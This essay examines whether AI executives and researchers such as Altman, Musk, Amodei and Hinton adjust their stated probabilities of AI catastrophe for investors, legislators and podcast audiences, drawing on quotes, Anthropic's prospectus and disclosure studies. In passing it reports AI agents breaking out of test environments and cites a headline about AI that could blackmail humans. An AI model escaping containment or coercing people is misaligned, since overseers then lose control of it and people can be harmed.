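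In January 2023, Altman told a venture-capital audience that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". When he testified to the Senate subcommittee four months later, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out the 2015 sentence and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman replied by talking about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not told the senators his worst fear. Altman answered that he most feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong it could "go quite wrong".

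This is the best evidence of audience tuning in the table. Altman was describing the worst case on both occasions, only four months apart, but he gave the senators a milder description than he had given the investors. He chose the milder version after the senator had quoted a stronger one and Marcus had pressed him. No new evidence from those months would explain the change from the end of everyone to significant harm.

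Even so, the case is far from conclusive. "Significant harm to the world" can include human extinction, and most people choose their words more carefully under oath than on a stage. The senator had also steered the conversation toward employment. Two weeks after the hearing, Altman and Amodei both signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman would probably not have signed it if he had wanted to keep the idea of extinction from legislators. He may have found the subject awkward to raise with them in person.

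Altman has since described the risk only in words. In September 2026 he told reporters that AI models were becoming superhuman in many ways and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). Without a number from any of these occasions, nobody can tell whether his estimate changed over the eleven years.

### Musk's steady range

Musk told American state governors in 2017 that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation and urged them to regulate it early. In September 2023, after a closed meeting between senators and technology executives, he told reporters that the chance of AI killing everyone was above zero but low. In October 2024, he told investors in Riyadh that AI would most likely be great but had a 10% to 20% chance of going bad. On Rogan's podcast in February 2025, he put the chance of annihilation at 20%.

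Musk's two numerical statements are nearly the same, though he made them to very different audiences. The shift from 15%, the middle of the first range, to 20% is 0.35 in log-odds, which rounding could easily produce. Going bad is also a broader event than annihilation, so a careful forecaster would have given it the higher probability. Musk gave annihilation the higher probability, which suggests that he wasn't distinguishing between them. He seems to have been expressing a general attitude that disaster is unlikely but far from negligible.

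"Low" in 2023 and "10% to 20%" in 2024 may also express the same belief, since many people would call a 10% chance low. If his estimate did rise, more than a year of AI progress could justify the increase. He also said in March 2024 that he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, so his number may partly reflect Hinton's judgment. newellstreet lists his estimate as a flat 20% for human extinction, omitting the range and his remark that things would most likely go well.

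None of the three gave a probability in the official settings in the table. All four figures came from podcasts or conversations on stage. This could be audience tuning, if executives think numbers sound too alarming or too flimsy for officials. A more mundane explanation is that interviewers ask for a number and legislators usually don't.

### Anthropic's warning to its investors

Readers can compare Amodei's 25% with what Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its first sale of shares to the public, which it released on 26 October 2026. US law requires a chief executive to sign such a document, though lawyers draft most of it. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse them or let them operate with a high degree of autonomy.

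The published accounts of Anthropic's IPO filing do not mention a probability of catastrophe. Boston 25 News goes through the main risks one by one, but neither it nor CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes one. The blogger thezvi's close reading, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, opens with ten main findings, none of which is a number for existential risk. If the company had given such a number, it would surely have been the most quoted figure in the document.

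Anthropic tells investors that concerns about catastrophic or existential risk have come from "within our organization" as well as from researchers, regulators and others, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. This statement leaves out the estimates given by the company's chief executive, who has said 25%, and by Hubinger, who has said more than 10%. Both estimates were already public, so omitting them hides little, but it changes how the risk sounds.

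Anthropic's warning changed little before publication. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reported that a draft Reuters had seen in September contained the same phrase about catastrophic or existential risks. Anthropic therefore used the same words in a draft that only regulators were supposed to see at the time and in the public version. But it always intended to publish the draft eventually, so this is only weak evidence against audience tuning.

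### What securities law does to a warning

Prospectuses contain warnings like this because companies that sell shares in the United States are legally required to describe the material factors that make the investment risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. When an event is uncertain, courts consider both its probability and its size, so even a small chance of an enormous loss can be material.

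If Anthropic were worth $2 trillion, a 1% chance of losing everything would cost its investors $20 billion on average, and a 25% chance would cost them $500 billion. A cautious lawyer would recommend including the warning in either case. Anthropic would probably have issued it whether its directors believed the chance was 1% or 25%, so the warning hardly helps a reader tell which figure they believe.

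The law also discourages numbers. Investors who lose money can sue over a misleading statement or important omission in a prospectus. Federal law protects many forward-looking statements by companies, but not those made in an initial public offering. If Anthropic wrote "5%" and an accident followed, lawyers would ask why the figure was so low and what evidence supported it. "Could pose existential risks" is much harder to prove wrong. An executive who gives a probability on stage might therefore approve a prospectus without one, without having changed his mind.

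Anthropic's prospectus presents human extinction as a risk to shareholders. It also warns that a serious accident could bring regulation and damage the company's reputation, which "could adversely affect our business". In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had asked how the lawyers would handle such a risk and tried drafting the section itself.

The length of a company's risk warnings is a poor guide to how worried the company is. Risks fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words in the section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling list of risks. Most of the risks Anthropic lists are ordinary ones, such as competition, a shortage of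 computing power and reliance on a few large customers. A longer list protects the company better in court, whatever its managers believe.

### What other companies disclose

Companies that are already listed face similar rules in their annual reports. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 such reports from over 7,000 American companies. The share mentioning AI among their risks rose from 4% in reports for 2020 to 43% for 2024. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not as part of their business.

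The researchers then closely read the AI warnings of 50 companies, including the ten largest American technology firms. The warnings were mainly about legal and competitive risks. The researchers found none about dangerous AI capabilities, the category that covers AI able to deceive people, develop weapons or copy itself. The large technology firms often blamed possible harm on third parties who might misuse their products.

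Tesla was one of the ten firms, and its report covered 2024, the year Musk, its chief executive, told investors in Riyadh that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of going bad. The contrast proves little, because a risk to everyone on Earth is not obviously a risk to Tesla's business, and the company has no duty to pass on his opinions about the global risk.

For *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies. These included annual reports, ethics principles and other material from company websites, not only documents that the law requires. The researchers recorded whether each company acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. Among the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none.

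Thirteen of those 100 companies develop general-purpose AI. Eleven of them acknowledged that AI could discriminate, but only two acknowledged that it could act against human goals or values. None of the 100 acknowledged that competition could lead developers to neglect safety, though AI risk experts in a companion survey had rated this among the most severe dangers.

Across all the risks, Saeri and colleagues found no reliable link between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it. The correlation was −0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.28, which includes a moderate link in either direction.

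Companies would produce results like these if they wanted to play down the worst dangers, but also if they reported only risks that could soon cost them money. Those risks would include a bank losing a discrimination case next year, but not superintelligence, over which no lawsuits are pending. The documents also date from early 2026 at the latest, before several incidents that summer in which AI agents broke out of test environments.

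Both studies leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies whose leaders matter most here, because neither had listed shares when the researchers chose their samples. Saeri and colleagues also counted an acknowledgement wherever it appeared, so their published results don't show whether a company tells investors less than it tells visitors to its website. That comparison would come closer to testing audience tuning, and the documents needed for it already exist.

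### Many speakers on one podcast

Lex Fridman's long podcast interviews with scientists and technology executives provide a larger collection of experts' own words. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the arguments about AI from 493 episodes released between 2018 and 2026. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

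The opposing sides mostly disagreed about causes and forecasts, such as whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and rarely about present facts. Pessimists backed their conclusions with slightly more premises than optimists did (an average of 5.85 versus 5.47). Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to argue more fully on this podcast. If so, they were adjusting the length of their arguments to suit their listeners, rather than changing their conclusions.

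These data can't show whether people adjust their estimates, because every guest was speaking to the same host and much the same audience. The researchers also make no claim about why people argued as they did. They were studying disagreement between people, so when they paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, they dropped pairs that came from a single speaker.

There were 40 such pairs on existential risk, out of 9,222. Some guests evidently drew both an optimistic and a pessimistic conclusion on the same podcast, sometimes perhaps in a single conversation. If someone quoted one half of such an interview to investors and the other half to a committee, the speaker would appear to have changed his view for each audience. A gap between two quotations is therefore evidence of tuning only if it exceeds the variation in what people say to one audience.

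To look for better evidence, researchers could apply the same method to hearings, earnings calls and several podcasts with different audiences, and compare what each person said in each place. Fridman's podcast alone supplied 364 appearances by guests who discussed AI risk.

### The charge of exaggeration

CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* (2025) reported that some people in Silicon Valley accuse Amodei of overstating the danger to help his company. Others call it "doom marketing", a phrase in Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Days after confidentially filing to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided its global peers agreed, so the suggestion did not commit it to slowing down alone. Boston 25 News describes the combination of enormous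 risk and enormous potential as, in some ways, the company's main selling point.

The charge has a plausible mechanism. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) argues that if AI is dangerous enough, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves, which gives investors a reason to expect more revenue. But this argument works best for threats such as cyberattacks, which a customer can pay to prevent, and not for human extinction, since no product could protect only its buyer from that. The same article reports that investors are concentrating on revenue and that doom doesn't necessarily come up in meetings with them, so a chief executive would gain little by telling them the risk is 25% instead of 10%.

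In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that talk of existential risk causes investment in AI. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while warnings were spreading, but they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation for both. This weakens the claim that warnings attract investment, though an executive who mistakenly believes it could still exaggerate the risk.

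The table gives this charge little support. Amodei gave his higher figure to an audience in Washington, Musk gave investors no higher a figure than he gave Rogan's listeners, and Altman first warned about AI before he had an AI company to promote.

### The charge of playing it down

Others make the opposite accusation, that executives are more frightened than they admit. Coxon made it about his former colleagues, and thezvi makes it about Anthropic's prospectus. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, so it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated AI alignment as a fairly ordinary problem. Reporters found the warnings in the same filing extreme, but they were comparing it with other companies' prospectuses. The comparison thezvi makes, with what Anthropic's people say elsewhere, is more relevant for detecting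 audience tuning.

Altman's answer to the senators and the lack of a figure in Amodei's testimony both support the charge. The disclosure studies are also consistent with it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that American companies understated their climate and cybersecurity risks until regulators pressed them, so it would be unsurprising if they did the same with AI.

Executives have an obvious motive to give legislators low estimates. Their companies have much to lose from strict regulation, and a legislator who hears "25%" may well ask why they should be free to continue. Amodei nevertheless said 25% in Washington, at an event run by a news organisation, which he would have avoided if he were determined to keep legislators calm. The charge that executives play down the risk to reassure legislators is more convincing for formal documents and hearings than for public statements in general.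 Even in formal documents, fear of lawsuits can explain the same restraint.

### The view that they mean it

Amodei says his concerns are genuine. He told CBS News that people can already verify some of what his company says, that the rest depends on the future, and that "we're calling it as best we can". An insincere speaker would say the same, so his record is better evidence. His estimate stayed within or at the edge of one range for two years, in front of different audiences. Musk's figures are just as stable. Both Musk and Altman were describing AI as a threat to humanity's existence years before ChatGPT made the subject profitable.

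Candour may also be risky. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company's risk factors include Amodei's reputation. An executive whose standing affects the share price takes some risk whenever he says something that many people find absurd.

However, a consistent figure does not prove sincerity. Amodei might say 25% because he believes it or, like the participants in the commitment experiments, because he has said it before. Repeating the figure might also have persuaded him, in which case he would be sincere but have a poor reason for believing it.

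An executive can be sincere and still adjust what he says to his audience. He could believe the risk is 25%, say so to an interviewer, leave the figure out when he writes to senators and let lawyers turn it into "could pose existential risks" for investors, all without lying. The simplest explanation of the figures in the table is that the speakers believe them, and audience tuning is a reasonable explanation of why the figures are missing from statements to some audiences.

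### How many speakers a real test would need

Three executives are far too few to show whether people generally adjust their estimates. A proper test would compare the figures that many speakers each gave to a worried audience and to a sceptical one, and average the differences in log-odds. Even if speakers didn't adjust to their audience, their two figures would differ because of new evidence, rounding and changes in the question. For example, these differences might have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, while the audience might have an average effect of 0.5, enough to move an estimate from 10% to about 15%.

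The usual formula squares the sum of two numbers, 1.96 for a 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. It multiplies the result by the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the effect:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 / 0.5)² = 31.4

The test would therefore need about 32 speakers, each with a comparable pair of figures, or about 126 to detect a shift half as large. In the table, only Amodei and Musk gave numbers twice, and neither was clearly describing the same event both times. With two speakers, the average shift would have to be about 2 in log-odds, such as a change from 10% to roughly 45%, for the test to have the same chance of detecting it. Even this is optimistic, because two speakers provide almost no information about how much such differences normally vary.

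Asking every speaker about the same event with the same deadline would help more than collecting more quotations. If this lowered the standard deviation to 0.5, about eight speakers would be enough by the same formula.

Researchers would also have to choose the speakers and classify each audience before looking at the figures. People tend to collect pairs of statements because the contrast caught their attention, and a sample built that way would appear to show tuning even if there were none. Researchers who classified audiences afterwards could call Amodei's listeners in Washington worried or sceptical, depending on which label fitted the 25%.

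## What speakers say about adjusting their own estimates

Public quotations can show that a speaker gave different answers to different audiences, but they rarely show whether he did so deliberately. A few people who speak about AI risk, however, have explained how they choose their words or figures. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, has come closest to admitting that he withholds a number.

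In a recorded question session in June 2024 with METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, Hinton said he actually thinks the existential risk is more than 50%, "but I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He then offered 10% to 20% as a plausible figure that takes into account the opinions of everybody he knows. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that Hinton had earlier described Yudkowsky as 99.999% confident of the danger, and disputes that number.

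His public answers since 2023 look like this:

| Date | Setting | Event and deadline | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | CBS interview | AI wipes out humanity, no deadline | None ("not inconceivable") |
| June 2024 | Questions from METR | Existential threat, no deadline | Over 50%, and 10–20% |
| December 2024 | BBC Radio 4 | Human extinction within 30 years | 10–20% |
| April 2025 | CBS interview | AI takes control from humans, no deadline | 10–20% |
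| July 2025 | Public talk | Catastrophe within 20 years | 20% |
| September 2026 | BBC interview | Human extinction | 10% is "not unreasonable" |

Hinton still worked for Google at the time of the first interview. The interviewer told him he could laugh the question off, and he put the chance "somewhere between" 0% and 100%. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, which transcribes the exchange, suggested at the time that he might put significant weight on the danger but not want a specific number on the record. According to TechSpot, he left Google weeks later so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without affecting the company. By giving that reason, he also implied that his employer had made him more guarded.

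The later figures describe different events, although they look steady. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports the 20% as a chance of catastrophic outcomes, which need not mean extinction. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* describes one Hinton estimate as the chance of extinction within 30 years "if unregulated", a condition missing from the December 2024 press report that Currier (2024) quotes. That report also presented 10% to 20% as an increase in Hinton's estimate, although he had given METR the same range six months earlier.

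### Withholding a belief or averaging it

Hinton's explanation to METR has two plausible readings. He may privately put the probability above 50% and state a lower figure because his colleagues would find the real one excessive, which would be audience tuning. Or more than 50% may be his independent impression and 10% to 20% his all-things-considered estimate, in which case he is telling the public what he believes after allowing for the chance that his colleagues are right.

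The second reading works arithmetically. In the 2022 poll of machine-learning researchers, the typical answer was 5%. If Hinton gives his own 50% and a peer view of 5% equal weight, and averages them in log-odds:

- 50% gives ln(0.50/0.50) = 0
- 5% gives ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94
- the average is −1.47, which converts back to about 19%.

To reach 10%, he would have to give his peers' estimates about three-quarters of the weight. Neither weighting is unreasonable for someone who says nobody has a good method. But his own figure was more than 50%, and if it was 70%, the equal-weight average would be about 26%, which is outside his range.

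The result also depends heavily on whose opinions he counts. Hinton shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio, who has said 20%, and Yann LeCun, who has put the risk below 0.01%. Averaging 50%, 20% and 0.01% in log-odds gives about 3%. Adding a fourth person at the 99.999% that Hinton attributed to Yudkowsky raises the average to 56%. A simple average of the percentages is less sensitive to such extreme views, but it still rises from 23% for the first three people to 43% for all four. The equal-weight calculation therefore shows only that sincere averaging could produce his range, and he almost certainly didn't do any such calculation.

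He admits that he withholds a number ("I don't say that"), and "I actually think" suggests that the number is his real belief. But people often use "I think" for the conclusion of their own reasoning, even when they would bet on something closer to the average view. His reason for withholding it, that other people think the risk is lower, is also ambiguous. He might take their disagreement as evidence that he is wrong, or he might be reluctant to sound extreme.

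The settings in which he gave these figures also fit both readings. He volunteered the higher figure to people who study dangerous AI capabilities, while press accounts of his later broadcasts give only the lower ones. He may have softened his views for the general public, or he may have given journalists his best overall estimate and explained to specialists what went into it. His answer in September 2026 does little to settle the question, because he was commenting on somebody else's number. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he told the BBC 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate". He also said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate, a remark Harford quotes with approval.

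The second reading seems somewhat more likely, because Hinton gave both figures and explained where the lower range came from on a recording anyone can watch. Even on that reading, listeners who hear only "10 to 20%" could count other people's opinions twice. Suppose Hinton's own reasoning leads him to 50%, but he announces 19% after allowing for the opinion of a colleague, who announces 5%. A listener who treats the two announcements as independent and averages them in log-odds gets 10%. That listener has unknowingly given the colleague's opinion three-quarters of the weight and Hinton's one-quarter.

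Something similar may have happened between Hinton and Musk. Musk had already said that he probably agreed with Hinton when, in 2025, Hinton told CBS that he was in the "unfortunate position" of agreeing with Musk on 10% to 20%, an estimate he called "just a wild guess". If each partly relied on the other, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be.

Campaigners have quoted the other half of his remark. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* gives the "more than 50 percent" and leaves out the 10% to 20%. It describes the figure as personal, and *But experts don’t all agree about the risks*, on the same website, calls it his "independent personal assessment". But neither page mentions that Hinton considers a much lower figure plausible. Someone who saw the two figures quoted separately could easily think that Hinton gives different estimates to different audiences.

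### Softer concerns in front of officials

Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has accused people in his own field of hiding how worried they are. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official was much more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, and told the guests it could start in as little as three years.

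If the guests shared Soares's fears, they did not know the official's view, wrongly assumed it was sceptical, and tuned their message to match. However, the official knew who was at the table and could have been tuning too. Soares mentions the objection that politicians only say what their supporters want to hear. He also reports that members of Congress who praised his book in private would not endorse it publicly, which suggests that at least some of them adjust what they say to their audience.

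His other main example is SB 1047, a California bill that he says more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. A friend who helped write the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it had been too timid, because politicians took it for an attempt to regulate an ordinary industry. He concedes that the episode is consistent with both views.

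In none of these cases does anyone state a lower probability than they believed. A speaker who believes 25% and says so apologetically has softened only her tone, and one who talks about bioweapons instead has given no figure for extinction. Soares says that by "cowardice" he means content rather than tone, and his examples are mostly of people changing the subject. They support the view that missing figures may reflect audience tuning, but they are not evidence that the figures people do give are too low.

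People who change the subject aren't always hiding a belief, either. Some people in Washington worry about AI-enabled bioweapons in their own right. When a commenter raised this, Soares asked whether the same people would still put bioweapons first if everyone already accepted that the race to superintelligence was suicidal. He bet that they would not. The question is sensible, but only those people can answer it, so his answer is a guess.

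Two years earlier, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who co-founded the AI company Conjecture, had made a similar charge in an essay called "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy". They described people who wanted AI progress to stop but argued publicly for milder policies because they feared they would lose credibility by sounding extreme. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, even though these people avoided outright falsehoods, because listeners would predictably end up believing something false. Their account is useful because they say people described this approach to them as a deliberate strategy. But it is second-hand, and it too concerns policies more than probabilities.

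A representative of the campaign group ControlAI, describing what it learned from more than 70 meetings with lawmakers, said that no two conversations had been the same. That could mean the group tuned its message to each lawmaker, or just that lawmakers asked different questions. The representative didn't mention holding anything back, though one admiring reader assumed that part of the skill is knowing what to hold back when first approaching someone.

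### What Shlegeris disputed

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied to Soares. He agreed that people shouldn't seem ashamed of their views, but thought it a mistake to present a claim as obvious to listeners who don't find it obvious. He said he tries to signal, by his words and tone of voice, that "AI is a huge deal" is easier to accept than the idea that AI might want to take our stuff. He can adjust to his audience in this way without misstating a probability.

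Soares then suggested how expert disagreement might mislead officials. People in AI safety argue about whether the chance of catastrophe is 25% or over 90%. When an official asks one of them how bad things look, she answers as a participant in that argument and sounds unsure. The official never learns that she is confident the whole enterprise is reckless, a view both camps may share.

Shlegeris was "pretty skeptical" that this was a big effect. He knew nobody who spoke to officials without conviction for this kind of reason, though he said he wasn't sure. Soares answered that, in his experience, most people who talk to officials lack the courage of their convictions. The two statements are compatible, as another reader pointed out, because Shlegeris doubted only one cause of timidity and did not deny that people tune what they tell officials.

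Other participants gave different explanations. One guessed that people sound uncertain mainly because they fear their position is unpalatable, which would be audience tuning. Another said he conveys uncertainty because he is uncertain, since someone who puts the risk at 25% can foresee many ways a campaign to stop AI would make things worse. A third complained that many people wish AI development would stop but tell outsiders that stopping is naive. Someone replied that this was an easy mistake, admitted to sometimes making it, and promised to state the wish more consistently.

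That admission is more informative than most of the debate, because the person was describing their own conduct and had nothing obvious to gain. However, they admitted only to leaving something out. Soares did point to one phrase that, like Clark's "non-zero chance", could disguise a number. He wrote that talk of "extreme risks" lets a speaker treat them as tiny one day and large the next.

People may also decline to give a number on principle. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, told an interviewer that he was not particularly confident in his answer and that asking for off-the-cuff numbers implies they matter more than they do. His reason would apply to any audience, so one could check it by seeing whether he refuses colleagues as readily as journalists.

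### Deferring to worried colleagues

Hinton lowered his figure to allow for less worried colleagues. Sempere (2023) describes pressure in the opposite direction in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, which he wrote partly to argue against his own earlier views. He felt uneasy about social pressure in his circle to accept an argument for high estimates outright instead of giving it some weight. He also found it suspicious that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI safety researchers live, often become more worried.

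An employee of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that encourages people to work on AI risk, explained in reply how they reach an estimate near 5%. The employee considers the arguments of knowledgeable people with high estimates, finds them fairly persuasive, and arrives at a lower but still substantial probability. They then reduce it further for worries like Sempere's, and call this deferring "at a discount". This is an unusually clear description of an all-things-considered estimate, and it shows that a modest estimate can depend a good deal on other people's high ones.

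The employee noticed that such discounting gives people with high estimates a reason to exaggerate. Another commenter agreed that the incentive could exist but didn't see people acting on it. This commenter also thought many people use 5% to mean "can't rule it out", since few ever say 0.1%. If so, two people who both say 5% may have quite different estimates in mind.

A defender of high estimates described the same community differently. He had found the idea of AI killing everyone strange, and needed time and peers to discuss it with before he could take it seriously. He thought the community had removed a pressure to dismiss the danger. Each account could be true of the person who gave it. Both also fit the research on shared reality equally well, because trusted colleagues can make a correct idea feel real as easily as a mistaken one.

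### Whether stating a figure changed anyone's mind

No prominent speaker on AI risk appears to have said that announcing a probability changed their beliefs. Several have reported large changes in their estimates without attributing them to their own statements. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his p(doom) had risen from about 20% to above 80% in two years. This is an increase of at least 2.8 in log-odds, but rapid progress in AI over those years is an obvious alternative explanation.

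The closest example to such a report points the other way. A member of an online forum posted a p(doom) of 80%, then revised it a week later to between 20% and 40% over the next 50 years. The writer explained that the first figure had included terrible outcomes other than human extinction, such as a few people owning all the AI while everyone else lived badly. By this account, the writer's fears had not changed, but redefining the event lowered the figure by 1.8 to 2.8 in log-odds. Stating the number in public may have helped the writer notice that it was unclear, a benefit the commitment experiments were not designed to detect.

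Speakers can also revise their estimates during a conversation. In February 2026, the political streamer Destiny raised his p(doom) at the end of an episode of *Doom Debates*, a podcast whose host is very worried about AI. He may have found the host's arguments convincing, or he may have wanted to be agreeable after an hour together. He was exposed to the arguments and the social pressure at the same time, so even he might struggle to say how much each contributed.

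### How far to trust these accounts

People are often poor judges of what influenced them. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but gave reasons such as quality, and nearly all denied that position had mattered. An expert who moves her estimate toward a trusted colleague's could likewise sincerely but wrongly credit his arguments.

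In 2023, when Jan Leike co-led a safety team at OpenAI, an interviewer told him that he put his own p(doom) between 10% and 90%. Leike replied that he would probably give the same range, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. He may already have held that view, since the range is wide enough to suit many people. But he heard the interviewer's estimate before giving his own, and no explanation from him could establish what he would have said if he had spoken first.

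Memory is another source of error. Soares recalled warning the drafters of SB 1047 that his advice would make the bill less likely to pass but improve the public conversation. He added that this "could easily be hindsight bias", since a few years had passed. Few people add such a caution when they describe how they spoke to an official, although they have usually retold the story several times.

Most of these speakers also have a stake in how others speak. Soares was about to publish a blunt book, and in his post he asks readers to preorder it. He offers the praise it received as evidence that bluntness works. Of about seven national security professionals he approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But he says that most people who work in AI, and most elected officials, declined to comment. By contrast, those who helped draft SB 1047 have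 an interest in believing that their caution was wise. Hinton had less to protect in June 2024 because he had already left Google, so his remark is more credible than a statement that served a campaign.

Self-reports are most useful for revealing intent. If a speaker says she kept quiet about extinction to avoid alarming a senator, she probably did, because admitting it doesn't make her look good. The lack of an admission is much weaker evidence that a speaker doesn't adjust her estimates. Suppose half of all speakers adjust their estimates to their listeners, and one in five of those both notices it and says so. If a particular speaker admits nothing, the probability that she adjusts hers should fall from 50% to only 44%.
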